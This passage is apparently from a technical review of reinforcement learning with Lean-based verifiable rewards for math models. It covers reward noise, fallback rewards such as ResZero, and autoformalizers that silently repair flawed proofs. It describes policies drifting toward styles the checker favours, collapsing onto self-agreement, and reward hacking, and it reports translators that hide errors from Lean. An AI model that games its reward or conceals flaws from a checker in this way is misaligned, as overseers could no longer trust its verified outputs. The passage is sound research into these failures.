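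*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in RLVR, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors don't depend on how a solution is written, and they mostly slow learning. Systematic errors depend on some property of the solution, such as its format, and a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. If a translator handles one style of correct proof better than another, its false rejects are systematic.

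Suppose a policy writes only correct solutions, some terse and some explicit, and the pipeline accepts 50% of the terse ones and 75% of the explicit ones (these numbers are invented). A typical GRPO group might contain four of each, with two terse and three explicit solutions accepted. The five accepted solutions each get an advantage of +0.77, and the three rejected ones get −1.29. The explicit solutions then average +0.26 and the terse ones −0.26, so the update favors the explicit style even though all eight solutions are correct.

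The effect builds up over training. The table below uses a simplified loop in which each round's mix of styles matches the mix among the solutions accepted in the previous round. GRPO would shift the mix in the same direction but at a different speed.

| Round (invented numbers) | Share in explicit style | Share accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 69% | 67% | 100% |
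| 5 | 88% | 72% | 100% |
| 10 | 98% | 75% | 100% |

The reward rises by a fifth while the mathematics doesn't improve. This may be harmless, or even welcome if people also prefer the explicit style, but it can also lower accuracy. Suppose the terse solutions are right 80% of the time and the pipeline accepts half of the right ones, while the explicit solutions are right 60% of the time and the pipeline accepts 90% of the right ones. Ignoring false accepts, the terse style earns a reward 40% of the time and the explicit style 54%. Training pushes the policy toward the less accurate style, and if the policy started with an even mix, its accuracy falls from 70% toward 60%.

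This pressure exists only when the pipeline translates the written reasoning, which JURY-RL doesn't do. But when a problem fails to formalize, JURY-RL gives all its solutions the fallback reward, so topics that Mathlib covers badly could contribute almost no verified rewards.

Direct evidence for this drift with Lean rewards is lacking, but studies of other verifiers provide some indirect support. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained with GRPO against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when its solutions were rephrased, so much of what it had learned was a way of writing. False rejects can also lower a model's performance. In another study, a model trained with a rule-based answer checker scored 51.82, compared with 54.46 after the researchers repaired the checker's false rejects. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) cites a more extreme outcome from earlier work,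 in which systematically skewed rewards made a model collapse onto a narrow range of outputs.

### Rewriting the proof before translating it

If translators prefer some styles, one remedy is to rewrite every proof in a style that they handle well. Wang and colleagues do this before translating. Their system turns the written proof into a chain of intermediate Lean goals and then looks for tactics that lead from each goal to the next. The rewriting step has four parts:

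- It removes explanations with no logical content.
- It removes descriptions of how to model the problem, since the formal statement already contains the model.
- It replaces words such as "obviously" and "similarly" with explicit reasoning, and spells out the structure of inductions and proofs by contradiction.
- If a proof isn't rigorous at all, it generates a new one.

On the test half of miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems in Lean, the system proved 62.1% of the statements using the original proofs and 69.2% with rewriting. The second run had a slightly larger search budget, and the researchers also corrected some of the written proofs by hand, so rewriting may not account for the whole gain.

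Any route to a proof counts as success in theorem proving, but a checker used for rewards should reject a proof that isn't rigorous at all. Regenerating such a proof discards the evidence of its lack of rigor. Even replacing "obviously" with an argument adds a justification that the policy never gave.

One of their examples shows how different the rewritten proof can be from the original. The problem is to show that amc + am + mc + ac ≤ 112 for natural numbers a, m and c with a + m + c = 12. The original proof rewrites the left-hand side as (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) − 13 and uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to show that the product is largest when all three numbers are 4. The rewritten version instead considers every value of a, m and c from 0 to 12, and the Lean proof checks all 2,197 combinations. The system's prompt advises ignoring the original proof altogether for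 number theory problems with a limited range of values. If a policy expanded the product incorrectly and still arrived at 112, Lean would accept the rewritten proof, and the policy would get a reward despite its faulty algebra.

Rewriting of this kind reduces false rejects but risks more false accepts. Another remedy is to keep the prose unchanged and discard rejections that don't come from a mathematical mistake. In the benchmark released with *LeanPRM* (2026), a model that checks written proofs, every incorrect proof first fails at a mathematical error.

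## What reward should a solution get when verification is inconclusive?

A pipeline can discard bad rejections only if it can identify them, which it usually can't during training. When Lean accepts no proof of the most common answer, the answer may be wrong, or it may be right and the translation or proof search may have failed. The eight solutions in the group still need a reward, even if that reward is zero.

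The reward for inconclusive cases affects a large part of training. In Chen and colleagues' run on Qwen2.5-7B, verification was inconclusive for 47.0% of problems at the start and 29.3% at the last checkpoint. When a model has to write the Lean itself, nearly every case can be inconclusive. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that such a model earned the reward on only 13.77% of problems in one test set and 4.35% in another.

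As the policy improves, a missing proof becomes weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. At the start of that run, 50.9% of the most common answers were right. The pipeline misses 12% of right answers, so we estimate that Lean missed a right answer on about 6.1% of all problems, or 13% of the inconclusive ones. At the last checkpoint, the same calculation gives 8.1% of all problems and 28% of the inconclusive ones.

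### Zero, plurality and random rewards

Giving every solution a reward of zero seems the safest choice because it avoids reinforcing errors. Every advantage is then zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model affects the policy, which learns nothing from the eight solutions or the failed proof attempts.

Another choice is to reward the plurality (most common) answer even though Lean hasn't confirmed it. As with any reward of 0 or 1, solutions with that answer then have an advantage of √((1 − v)/v) and the others −√(v/(1 − v)), where v is the share of the group that gave the answer. As v approaches 1, the positive advantage shrinks to zero and the penalty on each of the other solutions grows without bound. A lone solution with a different answer gets −2.65 in a group of eight and −7.94 in a group of 64. Clipping limits how far one update can move the policy, but it doesn't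 change the direction. Once all the solutions agree, the advantages are zero, so these updates can't move the policy away from the answer even if it is wrong.

Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards early in training but become unreliable later. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. A wrong solution rarely matches a wrong majority, so it usually gets zero. In one majority-voting run that they review, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, the accuracy of the policy's solutions fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. A policy can easily produce agreement without doing any mathematics. Chen and colleagues note that it could put the same symbol in the answer box every time.

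A random reward avoids favoring the consensus. Suppose one of the eight solutions, drawn at random, gets a 1 and the rest get 0. The rewarded solution has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38, so every solution has an expected advantage of zero, whether it is right or wrong. *Rate or Fate?* analyzes GRPO with noisy rewards and finds that training improves the policy only if correct solutions are more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones. Here both are equally likely to be rewarded, so the policy drifts randomly.

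### ResZero

ResZero, short for Residual-Zero, is Chen and colleagues' alternative. It takes reward away from the plurality answer and distributes it among the minority answers according to how many votes each has. Let α be the plurality's share of the group. For a minority solution i, let $z_i$ be the fraction of the other minority solutions that gave the same answer, and let $\bar{u}$ be the average of $z_i$ over the minority. Then

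$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\,\alpha + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{if } i \text{ gave the plurality answer} \\ \alpha\,(z_i - \bar{u}) + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant c sets the penalty on the plurality, and the term cα² makes the rewards add up to zero.

Chen and colleagues give an example of a group in which four solutions give answer A, three give B and one gives C. Lean has failed to prove A, so α = 0.5. Each B solution agrees with two of the other three minority solutions, so its $z_i$ is 2/3. The C solution agrees with none, so its $z_i$ is 0. The average $z_i$ of the four minority solutions is 0.5. With c = 0.1, each A solution gets −0.025, each B solution gets 0.5 × (2/3 − 0.5) + 0.025 ≈ +0.108, and the C solution gets −0.225. After GRPO's rescaling, the advantages are −0.24 for A, +1.03 for B and −2.14 for C.

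The experiments used c = 0.01, a tenth of the value in the example, which makes the advantages −0.02 for A, +0.84 for B and −2.42 for C. The update barely touches the unverified plurality answer, and mostly moves probability from the least popular answer to the runner-up. The only evidence for B is that three solutions agree on it, so ResZero doesn't count votes as evidence for the plurality answer but does count them among the minority answers. If C is the right answer, the one correct solution gets the largest penalty.

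When the minority solutions all give the same answer, or all give different ones, every $z_i$ equals the average and the reward takes only two values. GRPO rescales any two values in the same way, so the size of c no longer matters and ResZero becomes the plurality reward with the signs reversed.

| Votes in a group of eight | Pay the plurality: supporters / dissenters | ResZero (c = 0.01): supporters / dissenters |
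|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | +1.00 / −1.00 | −0.02 / +0.84 for the three, −2.42 for the one |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | +1.00 / −1.00 | −1.00 / +1.00 |
| 5, 3 | +0.77 / −1.29 | −0.77 / +1.29 |
| 7, 1 | +0.38 / −2.65 | −0.38 / +2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues multiply the signal by α so that it is strongest when the policy is most confident in an unverified answer. GRPO removes most of this effect because every term in the formula contains a factor of α, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the table, the penalty on each supporter falls from 0.77 at a 5–3 split to 0.38 at 7–1, and is zero when the group is unanimous. The multiplier would matter in a training method that doesn't rescale rewards.

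The cancellation may also explain how training responded to c. When Chen and colleagues set c to 0, the number of different answers per problem fell sharply during training. Every positive value they tried kept it high, although c = 0.1 slightly lowered accuracy. In groups where the reward takes only two values, any positive c gives the same advantages, while c = 0 makes them all zero.

### The ablation

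Chen and colleagues compared the fallbacks by training each of their three models four times, changing only the reward for inconclusive cases. The table shows average percentage scores over the same nine benchmarks as before. For reference, it includes plain majority voting, which doesn't use Lean.

| Reward when inconclusive | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
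| Zero for all | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Random | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Pay the plurality | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Majority voting, no Lean | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |

Rewarding the unverified plurality answer made both Qwen models, but not the Llama model, collapse on hard problems. Neither Qwen model solved any AIME problem from either year, even with 16 tries at each. On AMC, another US high-school competition, they scored 9.6% and 14.8%, compared with 20.8% and 22.4% before any training. Their scores on grade-school word problems stayed high, at 82% and 91%. That pattern would fit a policy that had learned to give the same answer across attempts whenever a problem was too hard to solve, though Chen and colleagues don't report what the collapsed models wrote.

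If the fallback rewards the plurality answer, that answer gets 1 and the rest get 0 whether or not Lean finds a proof. Lean's verdict then has no effect, so the setup should be identical to plain majority voting. Yet the two differ by 4.4 points on the smaller Qwen model and 7.3 on the larger. Chen and colleagues say that rewarding an unverified majority reinforces a false consensus, but plain majority voting does the same, so that doesn't explain the gap. Either the two implementations differ in a way that the paper doesn't describe, or two runs with the same reward can end up several points apart. The second explanation is plausible because collapse can depend on chance. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained against a judge model collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in the random seed.

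If runs do vary that much, ResZero's lead over zero reward, which is 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points on the three models, is too small to establish from one run each. The error ranges that Chen and colleagues give appear to come from sampling a trained model repeatedly, which doesn't capture differences between training runs. ResZero does come out ahead on all three models, and by more when the model gets several tries, with leads of 11.4, 4.2 and 2.7 points on the mathematics benchmarks. Zero reward is a respectable baseline, and random rewards are clearly worse.

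### When is ResZero worse than skipping the problem?

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the update favors correct text over wrong text when the advantages of the correct solutions have a positive sum, and wrong text over correct text when that sum is negative. Skipping the problem makes the sum zero, so a fallback is better than skipping if the sum is positive and worse if it is negative.

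In a 5–3 split, ResZero gives the five solutions with the unverified plurality answer a total reward of −3.87 and the three dissenters a total of +3.87. If neither answer is right, the group contains no correct solution to favor. ResZero therefore beats skipping on such splits only if, given that Lean found no proof, the dissenters are more likely to be right than the plurality. If four dissenters give four different answers, a right plurality loses 4 in total while a single right dissenter gains only 1, so the chance that one of the dissenters is right must be more than four times the chance that the plurality is.

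We can compare the estimated share of correct plurality answers that the pipeline missed with the share of problems where a correct minority answer lost the vote.

| Share of all problems, Qwen2.5-7B run | Start | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality right, but Lean found no proof (estimated) | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| Plurality wrong, some minority solution right (measured) | 7.6% | 5.4% |

The second row is an upper limit on the problems where ResZero could reward a correct solution, since Lean also accepts some wrong plurality answers and those groups never reach the fallback. So early in training ResZero has about as many chances to help as to harm, and by the end it has fewer chances to help than to harm. Recall would have to exceed 92% for the two to balance at the last checkpoint. This suggests testing a schedule that uses ResZero early and switches to zero reward once the policy is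 usually right.

Most groups with a wrong plurality contain no correct solution, and *Rate or Fate?* makes the general point that GRPO can only amplify solutions the policy already sometimes produces. ResZero can still help in these groups by discouraging the policy from settling on one wrong answer, which would make a correct one less likely to appear later.

The estimate covers only one update, though, and a policy adapts to its rewards over many. In the ablation, rewarding the plurality did far worse than skipping on two of the three models, although by the same arithmetic it should do better at the last checkpoint, where an unverified plurality answer is more likely to be right than the dissenting ones. A policy can learn to agree with itself and be rewarded for it as long as Lean fails. It can't exploit ResZero in the same way, because a minority answer that becomes popular enough turns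 into the plurality and loses its bonus. This is probably the best argument for ResZero, and it doesn't depend on the minority being right.

The same property causes harm on problems that the pipeline can never verify, for example because the translator always mistranslates them. Suppose seven of eight solutions to such a problem are correct. Each gets −0.38 and the wrong one gets +2.65. Because the pipeline reuses stored verdicts, a right answer that failed once would presumably fail every time it appeared again. Training then repeatedly pushes the policy away from an answer it had already learned, until all eight solutions happen to agree.

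### Dropping the problem

A pipeline can also remove inconclusive groups from the batch. This has the same effect on the advantages as giving zero, but it frees a place for a verifiable problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, the open-source training system DAPO filters out groups in which all solutions have the same reward. With Lean, however, filtering shrinks the training set to problems that the autoformalizer and Mathlib handle well.

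Skipping doubtful updates can raise accuracy. In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on grade-school word problems with an unreliable verifier. Their method accepts an update, sends it to a second verifier, or skips it. Applying every update gave 70.5% accuracy. Skipping updates whenever the evidence fell below a calibrated threshold gave 73.2%, although the model learned from only 32% of the proposed updates. Adding the second verifier for borderline cases gave 74.1%, with 41% of updates used and about 16% more verification. Skipping a similar share at random gave 69.8%, so the gain came from choosing which updates to skip. The evidence is limited to small models, and none of the verifiers was Lean.

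### Trying harder to get a verdict

Giving JURY-RL's prover more attempts brings diminishing returns. On 500 MATH problems, raising the limit from 16 attempts to 64 increased the share of correct answers accepted from 87.6% to 91.1% and roughly doubled the running time, from 324 to 656 seconds.

It is also unclear how much the extra verdicts help the policy. Chen and colleagues trained with different attempt limits and found that validation accuracy ended up about the same, even with a single attempt. Recall is only about 30% in that case, so if half of the plurality answers are correct, the pipeline would apply ResZero to a correct plurality answer on about 35% of problems. Either these false rejects do little damage, or the benchmark score barely depends on the quality of the verdicts. A study covered by Gupta and Joshi gives some support to the second possibility. Random rewards raised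 Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still dispute why, and one explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. The gains didn't carry over to Llama models.

A prover could also use some of its attempts to try to prove that the candidate answer is wrong. Such a proof would settle the case and justify penalizing the plurality, as long as the translation is faithful. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) proposes a related approach for logic puzzles, in which Lean confirms true statements and a separate symbolic checker handles false ones.

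### Asking a learned judge

When Lean's result is inconclusive, a language model could judge the solution instead. Similar fallbacks have worked with simpler checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which uses a small verifier model only when a rule-based answer checker rejects a solution. The gain from repaired false rejects in the previous section came from TinyV, which made training steps 6% slower. VeriGate uses a learned model to score reasoning steps only when every solution in the group has failed. This avoided the reward hacking that appeared when the same kind of model supplied the main reward.

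A judge that reviews the answers Lean fails to prove would have a harder job than one that reviews a rule-based checker's rejections. An audit found that 38.5% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. If half of 1,000 proposed answers are right, the figures for the JURY-RL pipeline imply that Lean leaves about 60 right answers and 419 wrong ones without a proof, so only 12.5% of the unproved answers are right. If the judge makes mistakes independently of Lean and at the same rates as on the training set, it approves about 58 of these right answers and 128 of the wrong ones. About two thirds of its approvals are then wrong, and the combined system's precision falls to about 70%, below that of either verifier alone.

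The reward can give a judge's verdict partial weight. Gupta and Joshi report that adding a tool-based verifier's verdicts as extra weight in a majority vote improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, even though the verifier's precision was only 25–39%. Using the same verifier to filter out answers made results worse. Human labels are another option. In one study, labeling 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Problems on which Lean has failed seem like good candidates for human labels.

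### Partial credit and corrected rewards

A pipeline could reward partial success, such as a translation that compiles. In a system like JURY-RL, however, the autoformalizer translates the problem and one answer. Whether the translation compiles therefore depends mostly on the problem, so this reward can't distinguish among the eight solutions.

When partial credit does distinguish among outputs, it has mostly changed how models fail. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains a model to find values that satisfy a theorem's hypotheses but break its conclusion, and lets it abstain. With a pass/fail reward, the model succeeded 49.7% of the time and abstained 10% of the time. With partial credit for satisfying some hypotheses, it succeeded 50.2% of the time but abstained only 2% of the time, since a wrong attempt now earned more reward than abstaining. *Leanabell-Prover-V2*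 (2025), which trains a model to write Lean proofs, tried three finer-grained rewards. The one based on the number of tactics did slightly better than a pass/fail reward, and the other two did slightly worse.

If the pipeline's error rates are known, one can correct the training update for them instead of choosing a special reward for inconclusive results. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) simulated a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Qwen and Llama models trained with the correction performed nearly as well as those trained with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi report smaller gains with real verifiers, 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. The method assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Lean pipelines probably violate this assumption, since they fail more often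 on some kinds of mathematics than on others.

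## Can a flawed proof pass because the autoformalizer repairs it?

A flawed solution can pass if the autoformalizer, or the prover that finishes its work, replaces a flawed step with a correct one. This is called silent repair. For example, the lucky solution to 2x + 3 = 17 becomes a sound Lean proof if the autoformalizer writes `2 * x = 14` where the solution has 2x = 16. Inconclusive results show up in the training logs, but a silently repaired solution looks the same as a correct one.

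Strong models do this too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The written proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that it is nonnegative because both factors are. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. They asked for this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, and the model returned a correct proof with the correct roots. A repaired proof could look like this, where `ring` checks an algebraic identity by expanding both sides:

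```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h₁ : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h₁]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2` in the second line, and `ring` would fail there. This single exchange shows that the problem exists in a current model, but not how common it is.

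The model also replaced a correct argument. The theorem was that the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum when A is a real symmetric matrix. The written proof changed basis to make A diagonal. The Lean proof skipped that step and used the symmetry of A to write the sum as a sum of squares. Both proofs are valid, but Lean's acceptance of the second is no evidence for the first.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Lean files that accompany OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of its input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is proved by a different calculation. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that Lean has confirmed the final theorem without confirming that lemma as written.

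### Why do autoformalizers repair proofs?

The models learn mostly from correct mathematics, and a prover in training does better by correcting a bad hint than by following it. According to *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), earlier research using compiler or prover feedback scores a translation by whether it compiles or a later proof succeeds. A repaired proof does well on both measures.

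The instructions also encourage the autoformalizer to repair flawed proofs. Gui and colleagues used a prompt that asks for Lean that compiles, as is standard for such models. A faithful translation of a wrong proof usually doesn't compile, so a model can't always produce Lean that compiles and also follow the text.

Many pipelines also return Lean's error messages to the model and let it try again. Bastounis and colleagues describe a loop that ends only when Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. The written proof is a guide, and nothing checks whether the final Lean proof still follows it. If the written proof is wrong, the loop can succeed only by departing from it. A loop of this kind repaired the matrix slips in Guo and colleagues' LeanSide.

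### What happens when one number changes

Gui and colleagues measured how often translators follow a change in the text. They started with 244 problems from miniF2F and 500 from MATH, each with a written proof, and made 2,637 edits of three kinds:

- A number edit replaces a number with another of similar size and the same sign, such as 49 with 48.
- A symbol edit reverses an inequality or swaps an operation for its inverse, such as + for −.
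- A deletion removes the stated justification for a step and keeps the step's conclusion.

A language model marked the places where an edit was possible, and a program made the edits. Of the edits, 1,274 changed a number or symbol in the proof, 1,042 changed one in the theorem statement, and 321 deleted a justification. An automated comparison confirmed that each edited text differed from the original in exactly one place.

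Seven models then translated the edited statements and proofs. Four are Lean provers that Gui and colleagues prompted to translate, and one is the general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, are systems for translating whole proofs. A language model labeled each output faithful if it contained the edited number or symbol, reverted if it contained the original, and unclear if it contained neither. For a deletion, a faithful output left the claim unproved or assumed it, while a reverted output supplied a proof.

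The table shows the share of outputs that the judge labeled faithful, counting only those it could label faithful or reverted. Each figure is an average over the two problem sets, and the first two columns also average over number and symbol edits.

| Model | Edit in the proof | Edit in the statement | Justification deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 1.7B | 6% | 80% | 51% |
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 5% | 69% | 28% |
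| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 8% | 64% | 30% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 7% | 59% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| ProofBridge | 42% | 72% | 21% |
| ProofFlow | 26% | 56% | 31% |

The first five models followed an edit in the proof 6.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for ProofBridge and 26.1% for ProofFlow. In one problem, the edit changed 4 = 2² to 4 = 5², but ProofBridge still wrote `4 = 2 ^ 2`.

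These percentages leave out the many unclear outputs. By the counts behind the table, the first five models carried a proof edit into Lean in about 2% of all outputs, restored the original in 29%, and included neither version in 69%. Some unclear outputs are empty or broken, but often a tactic such as `norm_num`, which evaluates numerical expressions, closed the proof without the number ever appearing. Lean then never checks the error, just as when the model restores the original.

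ProofBridge and ProofFlow are equally faithful by this count. Each carried the edit into Lean in 254 of 1,274 attempts (20%). ProofFlow's percentage in the table is lower because it writes out more intermediate values, which makes more of its reversions visible.

Every model kept edits to the statement more often than edits to the proof. Gui and colleagues suggest that this is because the models write a proof to fit the statement, so a change there affects everything that follows, whereas a changed line in the proof conflicts with the lines around it. Gemini still restored the original statement in 73–86% of the outputs that could be labeled, which Gui and colleagues attribute to a strong tendency to recall the original problem or work it out again.

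The models usually filled in deleted justifications too. The smallest Kimina model seems to be the best at leaving gaps open, but about two thirds of its faithful outputs have an empty proof. Without the empty proofs, no model left the gap open more than 40% of the time on either problem set.

### Did Lean notice?

The reward depends on whether Lean accepts the output. Gui and colleagues also report how often each model's output compiled, both for the original texts and for versions with a number changed in the proof.

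| Model | miniF2F, original | miniF2F, number changed | MATH, original | MATH, number changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 44.7% | 41.9% | 49.2% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.3% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| ProofBridge | 37.3% | 36.1% | 33.2% | 33.9% |
| ProofFlow | 26.6% | 17.4% | 27.4% | 19.6% |

For Gemini and ProofBridge, a wrong number in the proof made essentially no difference to whether Lean accepted the translation. ProofFlow's acceptance rate fell by about a third, so it was the only one of these four for which Lean's verdict was much help in detecting the wrong number. The three other provers' acceptance rates rose in some cases and fell in others.

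A few of these acceptances are legitimate, for example when a changed premise still implies the conclusion. A faithful translation can also compile for bad reasons, such as when the edit makes the hypotheses contradict each other or the translator leaves the affected step as `sorry`.

Gui and colleagues also asked a language model to judge whether each Lean proof carried out the same steps as the written proof. On the miniF2F proofs with a changed number, 41 of Gemini's 241 outputs (17.0%) passed Lean, a check of the statement and this check of the proof. Only 3 of the 241 contained the changed number, so at least 38 passed every check without it. The judge's instructions allow for differences in wording and level of detail, and the judge apparently missed the difference of one number in these cases.

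### How far to trust the numbers

The labels look reliable. For number and symbol edits, the judge had to copy the value it found in the Lean text, and this value matched its label in 96.7% of 16,212 cases. One of the researchers checked 150 labels by hand, including 50 for deletions, and questioned only two. The broader judgments about whether a statement or proof matches its source are less certain. A second model agreed with the judge on 88.5% of statements and 84.5% of proofs, and a manual check supported 94 of 100 statement verdicts and 90 of 100 proof verdicts.

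The study covers competition and undergraduate mathematics and uses one output per input. Gui and colleagues trained ProofBridge themselves from its released code, which lacks a component that retrieves similar proofs. They note that a prompt or training objective that rewards keeping errors might give different results.

These errors are also artificial, which is another reason for caution. An edit changes one line and leaves the correct lines around it, so the original is easy to reconstruct. When a model or a student makes a real mistake, later lines often depend on it, as in the solution that continues from 2x = 16 to x = 8. LeanSide mistranslated only 19% of students' incorrect steps. It translated claims one at a time and had explicit instructions not to fix them, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that repair rates above 90% are not inevitable.

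### Rewording the same proof

The other half of the study kept the mathematics fixed and changed the wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 each rewrote every statement and proof twice, once in free form and once as numbered steps. Including the original, each of the 744 problems had five versions. An output counted as fully correct if Lean accepted it and the judge found that both the statement and the proof matched the source.

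Rewording the proofs changed every model's success rate. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 rose from 1.2% on the original miniF2F proofs to 12.7% on one of the rewritten sets, while ProofBridge fell from 21.3% to 17.6%. ProofBridge led Gemini by 4.1 points on the original wording but trailed it on all four rewritten versions. On MATH, rewording lowered Gemini's score from 26.4% to around 24%.

Much of the variation in individual verdicts comes from chance. Gui and colleagues sampled eight outputs per input for three of the models. With ProofBridge on miniF2F, two outputs for the same text differed in full correctness 18.4% of the time, compared with 20.1% for two outputs for different wordings. Across the three models and both problem sets, changing the wording raised this rate by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

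Sampling more outputs and keeping the first one that compiles raised ProofBridge's compile rate on miniF2F from 37.9% to 87.3%, but the share of differently worded pairs whose results disagreed also rose, from 20.2% to 24.7%. A reward pipeline that sampled this way would accept many more proofs. Because Lean is the only filter, a flawed proof would get the reward even if seven attempts preserved its error and only the eighth repaired it.

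### False steps that become provable

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests translation into Lean one reasoning step at a time. It takes 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, and uses GPT-5.2 to make a false version of each. Eight translators turned both versions into Lean statements, and a prover then tried to prove each statement and its negation in Lean. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had almost certainly changed the meaning. Three language models judged 97.8% of the altered steps to be false, and humans who checked 219 examples broadly agreed.

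All four translators that were fine-tuned for translating into Lean often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel's 8-billion-parameter translator, a smaller relative of the one in JURY-RL, was the best at translating correct steps and the worst at preserving errors on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues also tried cruder errors, made by a program that changed a number or an operator. On the harder sets, Goedel's translations of these were provable 9 to 11 percentage points more often than its translations of the other errors. Cornish and colleagues think such errors are easier for a strong model to spot and correct, although the program occasionally produced a step that was still true.

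Some translations corrected the error outright. Given 2 × 54 = 118, StepFun's translator wrote a theorem with the right product, 108. Others left the error in place and made it provable:

- GPT-5.2 turned a false claim that a line segment has length 12 into the statement 12 = 12.
- Claude Opus 4.7 added the false equation as a hypothesis and then proved it from that hypothesis.
- Qwen Plus translated the false identity 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) for natural numbers n, where Lean rounds both fractions down to 0.
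- Kimina's translator dealt with a false consequence of 3ˣ = 5 by making x a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so Lean can derive anything from it.

The four general-purpose models made false steps provable less often than the fine-tuned ones. They are also much larger, and they were prompted not to correct mathematical errors and to expect Lean to reject false statements, so it is unclear whether the model or the prompt made the difference.

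### What repair does to the reward

An autoformalizer can't make a false theorem provable by repairing its proof, so a solution that ends in a wrong answer still fails. If the theorem is true, any proof of it can pass, however flawed, because an autoformalizer that repairs every error needs only the statement. The pipeline is then equivalent to checking the final answer, but takes more computation.

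Suppose that Lean accepts a sound proof with probability a, and a flawed proof of the same theorem with probability qa, where q is the chance that translation hides the flaw. If a share m of the proofs is sound, the share of rewards that go to sound proofs is

$$\frac{m}{m + (1 - m)\,q}$$

The probability a cancels, so a better prover doesn't change this share. With half the proofs sound and q = 0.95, 51% of the rewards go to sound proofs, barely more than the 50% expected from random selection. With q = 0.2, the figure is 83%. Both values of q are illustrative, but the compile rates for Gemini and ProofBridge suggest that q can be close to 1 for small errors.

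When q is near 1, sound and flawed proofs have nearly the same expected advantage in GRPO. This most affects problems that ask for a proof, the ones Lean was supposed to be useful for, because all eight solutions in a group attempt the same true theorem. Which of them pass depends largely on factors other than their reasoning.

A false statement fails the check only if the translator doesn't correct it. When a pipeline checks a final answer, the policy's answer is part of the statement. If the policy answers x = 8 and the translator "restores" the correct x = 7, the pipeline would certify a wrong answer. Gemini tends to undo edits to statements, so it may make this mistake. For proof problems, a pipeline can easily avoid this by preparing one Lean statement in advance and using it for every solution. For final-answer problems, it can translate the problem once and insert each answer, as Feng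 and Shi do.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

One option is to withhold Lean's error messages, which removes the feedback loop that rewards repair. *LeanPRM* does this by generating its Lean in a single pass. None of the studies above ran the same translator with and without feedback, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Withholding error messages is unlikely to be enough, because in Gui and colleagues' main test every model except ProofFlow translated in one attempt, and five of them still restored the original number or symbol in the great majority of the cases that could be labeled.

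A pipeline can also ask the translator to preserve errors and leave gaps open. The best evidence that this helps comes from two studies that used Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a prompt that asked for compilable Lean, the model undid most of Gui and colleagues' edits, even in statements. With Cornish and colleagues' prompt against corrections, it produced more refutable translations of false steps than any of the other seven translators. This isn't a controlled test of the prompt, because one study required whole proofs and the other only statements. LeanSide's results show that an instruction alone doesn't stop every repair.

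If the autoformalizer leaves gaps open as `sorry`, the reward must also reject any proof that contains `sorry`. If a prover fills every `sorry` before this check, the gaps disappear again.

ProofFlow writes a separate lemma for each proof step and records which earlier steps it uses. *ProofFlow* (2025) reports that the pipeline sometimes detected real flaws in written proofs, including algebraic errors and unstated assumptions. That fits with the drop in its compile rate after number edits, but when the edit was in the proof, it still restored the original in 59% of all outputs.

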